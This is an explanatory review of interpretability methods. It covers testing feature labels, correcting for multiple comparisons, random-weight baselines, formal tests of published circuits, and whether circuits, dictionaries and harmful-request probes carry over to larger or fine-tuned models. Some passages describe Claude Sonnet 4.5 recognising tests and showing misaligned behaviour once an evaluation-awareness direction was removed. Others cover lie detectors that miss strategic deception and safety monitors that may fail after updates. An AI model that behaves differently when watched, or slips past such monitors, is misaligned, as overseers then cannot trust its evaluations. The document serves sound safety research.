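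The insertion test may be too strict in some cases. It measures the rise in a feature's activation relative to how much that activation normally varies, and uses the insertion method with the strongest effect. If inserting "wait" raised a feature's average activation from 0.1 to 0.2 and the standard deviation was 0.1, this would count as a large effect, even if the feature averaged 5 on worked solutions. Reporting the activation as a fraction of its usual level on reasoning would separate such cases from features that respond fully to a single word. The study also tested features one at a time, so a group of features could still track reasoning together.

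The label "evaluation awareness" needs the same scrutiny, because a feature selected by comparing benchmark questions with ordinary chat could be detecting benchmark format, as Devbunova's first probe did.

| Broad name | Name that this evidence allows | Test that the broad name needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Text about deception or betrayal | Compare lies and honest answers in the same situation, including lies that do not mention deception |
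| Reasoning | Words and phrases common in worked solutions | Reword the solutions, and put the typical words into other text |
| Evaluation awareness | Benchmark format | Vary purpose and format separately, then test whether changing the feature alters behaviour |

### Testing a proposed name

For the strongest support, Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for near misses, deliberate counterexamples and a comparison with similar features.

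To test the label "a name that has already occurred" on a GPT-2 feature, a researcher could use near misses such as sentences with two different names, a repeated place name or a repeated ordinary noun. If the feature is active on every repeated word, "repeated word" is the better label. The researcher should then collect all the feature's activations, including weak ones, from a large sample of ordinary text and count how many fit the label. If another feature in the dictionary has the same label, passages that activate only one of the two may show a difference that the label should mention.

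None of these tests would justify the label "tells the model to avoid a repeated name". To justify it, the researcher would have to change the feature while keeping the reconstruction error, then check that the name movers attend less to the repeated name and that that name's score falls.

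## Choosing among explanations after seeing the results

A feature that passes all of these tests is less convincing if the researcher tested a hundred features and reported only the one that passed. Circuits and attribution graphs have the same problem, because researchers can choose among many prompts, settings and interpretations, and often do so after seeing some results.

### Where selection enters

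Researchers first select prompts, usually keeping only those that the model answers correctly. They may then try several extraction settings and show the clearest graph. They group the graph's features by hand and decide which path to describe as the mechanism.

A researcher with three templates, two ablation methods, four thresholds and two output measures can combine them into 48 different analyses. If the explanation is wrong but each analysis independently has a 5% chance of supporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or 91%. Analyses of the same model are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a reader who sees only the best result can't tell by how much.

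Choosing an explanation after seeing the results is legitimate in exploration, where the aim is to find a hypothesis. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet whose second line ends in "rabbit". They expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. Instead, their attribution graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. They changed their hypothesis to say that the model planned the rhyme in advance, then altered these features, which strongly affected the probability of the final word.

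To confirm a hypothesis, a researcher has to fix it first and then test it on new data. For planning in poems, the researcher would fix the position, the rule for choosing features and the strength of the intervention, then apply them to poems that weren't used to make those choices. Lindsey and colleagues took a step in this direction by settling their labels and feature groups before measuring the effects of interventions. They also tried to choose which cases to study before running these experiments. This keeps the results from influencing the labels, but the cases still come from prompts whose graphs were readable.

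### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they acknowledge that the published examples are successes and a "biased sample". They present the examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts, a claim that a few good cases can support.

The method has roughly a one-in-four chance of producing a satisfying graph for an unseen prompt similar to those the team tried. This estimate is rough because the team gives no counts. If 10 of 40 prompts succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 40%; if 100 of 400 did, the range would be about 21% to 29%. The estimate may not apply at all to other kinds of prompts, such as long conversations.

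The rate also doesn't show how often a satisfying graph is correct. If 80% of satisfying graphs were correct, a new prompt would have a 20% chance of getting a graph that is both. An unsatisfying graph doesn't show that the mechanism is absent, either. The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems it examined, and notes that in the others the model may not have planned, or the dictionary may have lacked the right features.

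### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Several explanations can pass the same test even if the researcher makes no selective choices. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, using two hidden layers of three neurons each.

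In the first of two searches for explanations, they ran every possible circuit by itself and kept those that gave the right answer on all the validation data. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and accepted an interpretation if the gates were consistent with the neurons' activations throughout the circuit. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, 45,543 in total.

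In the second search, the researchers started from two logical formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They required perfect interchange intervention accuracy, meaning that swapping the neurons' activations between inputs always had the effect the formula predicted. Both formulas had placements that met this criterion, 159 in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the formula search. Training one network on several logic gates at once lowered these numbers, up to about four gates. Language models perform far more tasks, so they may have fewer rival explanations, but nobody can enumerate their circuits to check. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209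 valid circuits.

Without noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so collecting more data could not single out one explanation. The explanation is therefore non-identifiable under these criteria. However, the explanations differ less than the totals suggest. For a second XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of a single circuit. Two differ only in the output neuron, which reads two earlier neurons, here called P and Q. One describes the output as "not P" and the other as "Q and not P".

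| Inputs to the network | P | Q | "not P" | "Q and not P" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both are 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No input produces this case | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two interpretations disagree only in the last row, which never occurs unless a researcher intervenes on P, Q or both.

### Testing rivals where they disagree

One reply to these results is that rival explanations are acceptable if they predict the model's behaviour and help people control it. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable, provided researchers state what the explanation is for. The reply works well for P and Q if the researcher is interested only in ordinary inputs, but less well if the researcher wants to intervene on the network, because P and Q may then predict different outputs.

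*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example where interventions distinguish between competing explanations. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces every output when B is ablated to 0. A circuit with only B does equally well, and so does a circuit with both. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between the first two, but setting A independently of X distinguishes all three.

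| Test | Actual output | Prediction from A alone | Prediction from B alone | Prediction from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is 1, force A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X is 0, force A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both nodes predicts both results. Someone who trusted the circuit with A alone might remove A to stop the behaviour and find that it continues through B. GPT-2's name movers and their backups pose the same problem.

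If no available intervention can distinguish between the rival explanations, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. Researchers studying a language model can report only the explanations they have found, and there may be others.

### Findings in untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which Bennett and colleagues scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The equivalent in interpretability is an explanation of a network known to lack the mechanism it describes, typically because the network's weights are random. Both flexible alignment maps and labels for sparse dictionary features can produce such explanations.

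To guard against this, a researcher can repeat the whole analysis on copies of the network with new random weights. If r of B random copies score at least as high as the trained network, then

p = (1 + r) / (1 + B)

A small p means random networks rarely produce a result this good. If three of 100 copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

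*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes, using 100 random copies each time. At every layer of BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive or negative did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the copies.

In a third experiment, probes on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the input word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation. When the researchers kept these vectors but randomised all the layers after them, probes on the last layer still explained about 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than this, which suggests that the model had learned something about location beyond what the word vectors contain.

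As with feature labels, a random network can score well because it preserves much of the information in its input. The sentiment probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence that BERT learned to compute sentiment, although BERT's activations may still contain information about it.

Comparing the model with copies whose weights are all randomised shows whether training made any difference. If the copies keep the trained word vectors, the comparison isolates what the later layers add.

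### Testing thousands of features

The salmon study produced a false result because its analysis did not correct for the number of brain locations tested. Researchers who search a sparse dictionary face the same multiple-comparison problem. If they test 10,000 irrelevant features at the 1% level, about 100 will pass by chance. Suppose the dictionary also contains 50 relevant features and the test finds 40 of them. The researchers then have about 140 discoveries, of which about 71% are false.

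The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. If researchers test 10,000 features and want the chance of any false discovery to be at most 5%, they can count a feature as a discovery only if its p-value is at most 0.000005. Such a strict threshold misses many relevant features, and the random-copy test needs at least 199,999 copies to reach it.

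A more practical aim is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false discoveries among the features selected. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with knockoffs, which are artificial decoys for the real features. The decoys reproduce the correlations among the real features, but the researcher generates them without using the labels. A classifier then learns to predict the labels from the real features and decoys together. Each feature's score is

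W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its decoy|

For an irrelevant feature, the decoy is as likely as the original to get the larger weight, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore gives an estimate of how many irrelevant features have W at or above t. For a false discovery rate of 10%, the researcher chooses the smallest t for which

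(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

If 40 features score at least 0.2 and three score −0.2 or less, the ratio is 4/40, so the researcher can select the 40.

Enkhbayar applied the method to a Pythia-70M dictionary with 32,768 features, using 4,096 labelled sentences from film reviews. He tested only the 512 most active features, a choice that does not depend on the labels, and selected 129. If the guarantee holds, about 13 or fewer of these should be false discoveries on average.

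The guarantee requires decoys that match the features' distribution. Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, which is a poor match for coefficients that are often exactly zero, so the true error rate could be higher.

He also concludes that the other 383 features carry no signal for the task, but this doesn't follow. The method limits false discoveries but can still miss features that carry signal, and two features with the same information can each look unnecessary when the classifier has both. A selected feature helps predict the labels given the other features, but the model doesn't necessarily use it.

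### Formal tests of published circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested six circuits that other researchers had described. Two were synthetic, made by converting known programs into the weights of small transformers. The other four were the indirect-object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, and two circuits from toy transformers: one that completes Python documentation and an induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence.

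The team used three strict tests. For equivalence, the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. For independence, the scores of what remains after removing the circuit should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores. For minimality, removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge that the researchers added at random. This last test uses a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges.

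| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Some of these failures are less serious than they look. A circuit fails the equivalence test if it scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt, but passes if it scores 3 points too high on half of the prompts and 3 too low on the other half. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weak evidence, because it means only that the test did not detect a departure. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss one.

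The team therefore also compared the circuits with random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the whole model, so their faithfulness is very unlikely to be due to chance. But both contained unnecessary edges, since removing about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and about half from the greater-than circuit hardly changed their faithfulness.

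Removing a whole circuit gave less reliable evidence. Replacing the activations of the indirect-object or greater-than circuit with activations from corrupted prompts did more damage than replacing those of the entire model. Setting the activations to zero did not produce this result, so the damage depends partly on the replacement values.

### A protocol fixed in advance

A researcher might want to confirm one of the mechanisms that Lindsey and colleagues found by exploration. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and their attribution graph shows one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the team replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

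Before testing other cities, the researcher writes down the prediction that replacing one state's features with another's will change the model's answer to the second state's capital. The researcher also writes down a rival explanation, that the model goes directly from the city to the capital, in which case the answer should stay the same. Finally, the researcher sets the rule for finding and grouping features, the layer and strength of the intervention, and what counts as success.

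Exploratory prompts are useful for these decisions, but the test needs held-out prompts, preferably about states the exploratory ones did not include. If the researcher adjusts the method after seeing the held-out results, those prompts become exploratory and the next test needs new ones.

The null model has to suit the experiment. A copy with random weights is a reasonable baseline for a probe, but it can't name capitals, so it would fail this test whatever the mechanism. It is better to keep the trained model and swap in equally active features unrelated to states. The researcher should also insert the California features into a prompt that asks for a state's largest city. If the model again answers "Sacramento" instead of "Los Angeles", the features may promote that word directly without representing the state.

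Finally, the researcher reports every prompt, including the failures. Suppose the model answers 50 of 60 held-out prompts correctly, the method finds usable state features on 30 of those, and the swap gives the predicted capital on 24. The swap succeeds on 80% of the prompts with usable features, but on only 48% of all the prompts the model answered correctly. The second figure is a better estimate of how often the method will succeed on new prompts that the model answers correctly, and readers can calculate it only if the report includes the 20 prompts on which the method found no usable features.

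## Carrying a finding to a larger or newer model

A held-out test shows whether an explanation works on new prompts, but only in the model the researcher studied. Developers keep retraining and replacing their models, and the models researchers have studied in most detail are far smaller than the ones most people use. A researcher who wants to rely on a finding therefore has to know whether it carries over to another model.

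### Which models researchers have studied

Researchers found the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* that most circuit studies still use models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer.

| Model | Parameters | What researchers did |
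|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | Traced a 26-head circuit by hand and measured the exact effect of every edge |
| Pythia, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models | 70 million to about 9 billion | Extracted circuits automatically, mostly from gradient estimates, and trained sparse dictionaries |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | Found some of the components behind multiple-choice answers |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not published | Drew attribution graphs for single prompts |
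| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not published | Read and edited representations |

The methods become less exact as models grow. Nobody has published a measurement of every edge in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its attribution graphs leave out much of the computation. Results can also become less stable. For example, repeated extractions agreed less on Llama-3.2-1B than on GPT-2 small.

### Reading and editing Claude Sonnet 4.5

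The most detailed published work on a commercial model in 2026 involves reading and editing representations instead of tracing a circuit. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduce the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activation changes the final layer's activations at the same and later positions, then average this over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words.

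When researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" during the count, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. The researchers can swap the strengths of two such words' directions in an activation, or remove a word's direction. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing their directions could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before.

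These experiments can show that a representation affects behaviour, but they don't identify the heads and MLP blocks that produce the effect. The lens replaces all the later layers with one matrix, so it skips the steps that a circuit would have to explain. The averaging can also hide an effect that depends on context. If a direction raises a word's score by 2 in half the contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero. The team found that the lens directions interact with the model's weights more broadly than other directions do. This is evidence about how the model shares information in general, but it doesn't explain how the model reaches a particular answer.

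An earlier audit of the same model, Sonnet 4.5, also worked without a circuit. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, reports that the model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests before its release, but had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. According to Nanda's team, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and worked better than sparse dictionaries, although the researchers understood very little of the model's internals.

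### What exact patching costs

One reason researchers rarely trace complete circuits in large models is the cost of exact patching, which takes two runs for every edge and prompt. The number of edges depends on how the components connect. In GPT-2 small, each head has three inputs: the query and key, which determine where it attends, and the value, which determines what it copies. Each of these inputs can read the token vectors and the output of every component in earlier layers. In the first layer, the 36 head inputs therefore have one source each. In the second they have 14, because the first layer adds 12 heads and an MLP block, and in the last they have 144. Over all 12 layers this gives

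36 · (1 + 14 + 27 + … + 144) = 31,320

edges into the heads. The MLP blocks, which also read the heads in their own layer, add 1,014 edges, and the output adds 157, for a total of 32,491.

The same calculation for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, gives about 1.59 million edges. Its heads share some key and value computations, so counting the shared inputs only once would give a lower figure.

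| | GPT-2 small | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 156 | 1,056 |
| Edges | 32,491 | 1,592,881 |
| Runs to patch every head and MLP block on 1,000 prompts | 156,000 | 1.1 million |
| Runs to patch every edge on 1,000 prompts | 65 million | 3.2 billion |

The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of heads. Each run also takes about 65 times as much computation on the Llama model, so the whole experiment takes roughly 3,000 times as much. A computer that could do 1,000 runs of GPT-2 small per second would finish the experiment on that model in 18 hours. At 1/65 of that speed, the Llama experiment would take more than six years. A model with 80 layers of 64 heads would have about 40 million edges.

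Gradient estimates such as EAP avoid this computation, but on a large model researchers can check only a sample of them. Measuring 1,000 of the Llama edges exactly on 100 prompts takes 200,000 runs and is enough to show whether the estimates are roughly right. The sample should include edges with both low and high estimates, because a gradient can miss an important edge entirely.

### Similar algorithms in larger models

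Researchers could avoid much of this work if larger models used the same mechanisms as smaller ones. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through training in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. According to Shao and colleagues' summary, similar algorithms recurred at different stages of training and in models of different sizes, although the components that carried them out varied. A claim such as "the model detects the repeated name and avoids it" may therefore hold in another model even when a claim about a particular head does not.

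The best-known attempt on a much larger model is a study by Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) of how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla picks the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Shao and colleagues cite it as evidence that mechanisms continue across scale. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) cites it as evidence against mechanistic interpretability as a whole, because the work took months and the components it identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Both readings have some merit, since the study shows that partial circuit analysis is possible at that size, but the failure on a new format means the explanation was incomplete. Circuits from GPT-2 small and from 7- and 8-billion-parameter models also failed on reworded prompts, so this kind of failure is not specific to large models.

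Shao and colleagues tested whether a circuit from a small model can predict one in a larger model. They give every head and MLP block in the small model an importance score and learn a matrix W that converts these scores into scores for the larger model. Suppose the small model has two components with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and the larger one has three. If W copies the two scores to the first two components and gives the third their average, the predicted scores are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. To train W, they mix clean and corrupted activations in the larger model according to the predicted scores, and adjust W until the output is close to that of the clean run.

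They then keep the highest-scoring components, measure faithfulness at many circuit sizes and summarize the results as the area under the curve. The table shows this score on multiple-choice questions. The last column, recalculated from the published scores, gives the improvement over an untrained W as a share of the improvement from direct extraction.

| Small model → larger model | Untrained W | Learned W | Direct extraction | Learned as share of direct | Share after subtracting untrained W |
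|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama 3, 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B → 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

The 103% is less impressive than it looks, mainly because direct extraction did so badly on the 3B Llama model. The learned W scored about the same there as on the 8B model, where the ratio is lower. For Qwen, transfer did little better than an untrained W. The figures for the learned W are also the best of up to three training set-ups, and the test set had only 50 questions.

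The small model's scores carried some useful information. When the researchers shuffled them before applying W to the 3B Llama model, the result on multiple-choice questions fell to 0.27. But on an easy set of science questions, the result with shuffled scores was still 0.40, compared with 0.47 for a W trained only on other tasks. In that case, W had evidently learned which components of the larger model are generally important.

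This method predicts which components matter but not what they do. Training rewards any W that reproduces the output, so a successful W does not prove that the heads it matches perform the same step. Training W also requires many runs of the larger model, so the method saves work only if researchers reuse the same W for many tasks.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, for example to turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model. The fine-tuned model has the same components, so a researcher can test the original model's circuit in it directly. Prakash and colleagues (2024) did this with entity tracking, in which a model keeps track of which object has which property. The models had 7 billion parameters, according to Tigges and colleagues. Tsatsos (2026) reports in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models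 despite Rotation* that the same components did the same job after fine-tuning, only more strongly.

This result may not apply to behaviour that fine-tuning is meant to change. Tsatsos also cites Nguyen and colleagues (2026), who found that how a model computes a refusal depends on the fine-tuning method, and that some methods produce a distinct mechanism. Fine-tuning may therefore replace the circuit for refusing harmful requests but leave a circuit for tracking objects intact.

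### When the mechanism survives but the tool fails

A probe or dictionary can stop working even though the mechanism is still there. Suppose the first number in an activation records whether a name has occurred before, and a later head reads that number. After an update, the model records this in the second number instead, and the head reads it from there. The model still performs the same steps, but a probe that reads only the first number fails.

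Conversely, if the update leaves the first number unchanged but the head stops reading it, the probe will work as well as before even though the mechanism is gone. A tool's accuracy after an update is therefore weak evidence of whether the mechanism survived.

### Dictionaries after fine-tuning

Kissane and colleagues (2024) tested whether sparse dictionaries trained on base models also work on the corresponding chat models. Tsatsos reports that the base dictionary for Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting the next word, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat model. But on the first version of Gemma 2B, the base dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. Galichin and colleagues (2026) found a smaller loss in newer Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, where base dictionaries reconstructed chat activations 7% to 8% worse. The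 features remained relevant but activated in different patterns.

Transfer can also depend on the layer. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They trained dictionaries on six layers of the base model and of its instruction-tuned version, then inserted both sets into the instruction-tuned model. At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the two sets changed the model's loss by nearly the same amount. At layer 27, the deepest one tested, the base dictionary raised the loss much more than the instruction-tuned one did, especially on text the model had written in response to instructions. Testing only a middle layer would have missed this failure.

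Similar reconstruction does not guarantee that the same features are active. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and compared its activations before and after. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the two sets of activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.960. The similarity of their feature coefficients, calculated with the same dictionary, was only 0.557 in the detailed results, although the introduction gives 0.509.

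Activations can have high cosine similarity before and after an update because they share a large fixed part. Suppose an update changes an activation from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. If the dictionary subtracts the fixed 10 and has one feature for each of the other two numbers, the coefficients change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and their similarity is 0. This may explain part of Chopra's result, but thresholds can also exaggerate a small change by switching features on or off. Adding random changes of the same size to the original activations would show how much feature similarity drops under any change of that size.

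Fine-tuning changes some features more than others. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematical examples and found that 100 features accounted for 25% of the total change. Accuracy on mathematics fell quickly when they removed the features that had changed most, but not when they removed random ones. They could also predict many of the changes before fine-tuning by putting worked examples in the original model's prompt. Of the 100 features that changed most with this prompt, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most after fine-tuning. Researchers could use this method to decide which labels to recheck first, but it can't replace the recheck, because the team assumed that a feature keeps its meaning after fine-tuning.

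### A probe that works after a rotation

Tsatsos tested whether probes that detect harmful requests still work after a model is updated. He trained them on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a distilled model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger reasoning model, R1. The training prompts included pairs such as killing a Python process and killing a person, so that the probes could not classify requests by alarming words alone.

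The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on held-out prompt types. On a separate set of 2,474 prompts, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

A simplified calculation shows why a rotation may have little effect on a probe's performance. If the difference between the two groups rotates 30 degrees away from the probe's direction, the probe still captures cos 30°, or 87%, of it. Suppose the scores in each group are normally distributed and the group averages were originally 3 standard deviations apart. The rotation reduces that distance to 2.6 and lowers the AUROC only from 0.98 to 0.97. In the distilled models, the probes kept more of the separation than the angle alone would predict.

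A stable AUROC does not ensure that a monitor will keep working after a model update. If the update raised every score by 2, the AUROC would stay the same, but a fixed alarm threshold could flag far more requests. Tsatsos also gave the models text without the formatting that chat models normally receive, so a monitor for a chat service would need its own test with that formatting.

The transferred probes also kept the weaknesses of the originals. On the separate set, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. They beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on the first set, but by as little as 0.03 on the second.

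All these successors came from the same base model as their probes. Tsatsos cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which directions for detecting hidden behaviour transferred between models with the same base but not between models with different bases. A probe may not fit a new base model at all, because activations can differ in length. They contain 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

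### Should researchers aim for full understanding?

Since tools can fail when a model changes, some researchers argue for explanations deep enough to carry over. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. He argues mainly that future AI systems will probably differ greatly from current ones, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to predict when it will stop working. A method that merely seems to work may fail without warning. He compares relying on such a method to fixing software by changing settings until the problem disappears.

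Gao wants circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and he points to progress on small models. His team trains models with few connections, in which around half a dozen neurons and attention channels can explain a behaviour about as complex as the indirect-object task. The original circuit for that task has 26 heads with 64 channels each. However, the team trains these models to be easy to interpret, so the comparison doesn't show that ordinary models contain circuits this simple. Gao acknowledges that the approach cannot scale to the largest models and that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests. He hopes a fully understood small model would reveal patterns that help explain larger ones.

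Nanda's team doubts that this is the best use of most researchers' time. It recommends choosing a task that measures progress towards a real safety goal, trying the simplest methods first and developing new ones only where those fail. Its main example is the Sonnet 4.5 audit, in which a simple direction solved a practical problem without any deep understanding. Another is the team's own work on sparse dictionaries, in which the researchers learned more from testing the dictionaries on tasks such as detecting harmful requests than from improving reconstruction. The team also warns that very small models such as GPT-2 small may have quirks that do not generalise.

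The team acknowledges that this approach can also mislead. A lie detector that only recognises statements such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a test and fail on a model that deceives strategically. The audit shows how a test can stop measuring what researchers care about. Gao's argument is strongest here, because a researcher who doesn't know why a direction works has little basis for predicting whether it will work on the next model. But the evidence on transfer doesn't clearly favour his approach. Tsatsos's probes kept working after large changes even though nobody had traced a circuit for them, and detailed circuits often fail on reworded prompts in the same model.

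An AI Frontiers article makes the more fundamental objection that neural networks are complex systems with no short mechanistic explanation. A few paragraphs can't capture a model whose weights fill terabytes, and a simplified explanation leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The article recommends studying representations spread across many neurons instead, much as meteorologists predict the weather without following every molecule. A reply to Gao's post argues that to be certain about one behaviour, a researcher would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could change it.

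These arguments are persuasive against a complete explanation of a large model but weaker against a circuit for one behaviour. A model needs many parameters because it does many things, but some of those things may have simple explanations. An essay in Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability journal, acknowledges that rigorous claims about circuits cover much less than a model's overall behaviour, but expresses hope that researchers can combine many of them. Nobody has shown that this works for a large model. Studying representations doesn't avoid the problem of unusual cases either, because a probe can rely on a shortcut that fails on new prompts.

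The article claimed in May 2025, before the Sonnet 4.5 audit, that interpretability had produced almost no practical benefits. The audit weakens that claim but supports the article's preferred method, because the researchers edited a representation without tracing its components.

A direct test of Gao's argument would have two teams predict, before a model is updated, which prompts will cause failures in the updated version. One team would have a circuit explanation, and the other only a probe or steering direction and its test results. Someone who had not made the predictions would score them. If the circuit team predicted more of the failures for the same amount of work, this would be evidence that deeper understanding carries over better.

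### What to retest after an update

After an update, the researcher should first check that the new model still shows the behaviour. It then makes sense to run the less demanding tests first, since their results help researchers interpret the more demanding ones. The tests below assume that the new model comes from the same base model as the old one.

| Order | Test on the updated model | What a failure suggests |
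|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconstruction | Insert the old dictionary at each layer used, on ordinary text and on the model's own answers | The dictionary needs retraining, though the mechanism may be unchanged |
| 2. Probe accuracy | Use the same labelled prompts and alarm threshold, in the format the model will receive | The probe no longer fits; train a new one to see whether the information is still there |
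| 3. Feature labels | Repeat the near misses and sample weak activations, starting with the features that changed most | The feature needs a new name, or no longer has a clear one |
| 4. Causal effects | Repeat the patches and ablations, with random changes of equal size as controls | The model may use the information differently, or another part may compensate |
| 5. Circuit | Measure the old circuit's faithfulness, then extract a new one with the same method | The mechanism may have moved to other components or changed |

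Suppose a probe for repeated names fails on a new version of GPT-2 small, but a newly trained probe works. The information is still there, so the researcher uses the new probe's direction for the causal tests. If patching that direction still changes which name the model prefers, but the old circuit is no longer faithful, the researcher then looks for other heads that detect the repetition and steer attention away from the repeated name. Finding them would support the claim that the new model uses the same algorithm with different heads.

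Not every project needs all five tests. A monitor that uses only a probe needs the second test, while a claim about how the model computes its answer needs the fourth and fifth even if all the earlier ones succeed. If the new model has a different base model, the old dictionary, probe and list of components are of little direct use. The researcher can still reuse the prompts, proposed steps and predictions, but has to train new tools before testing those steps and predictions.
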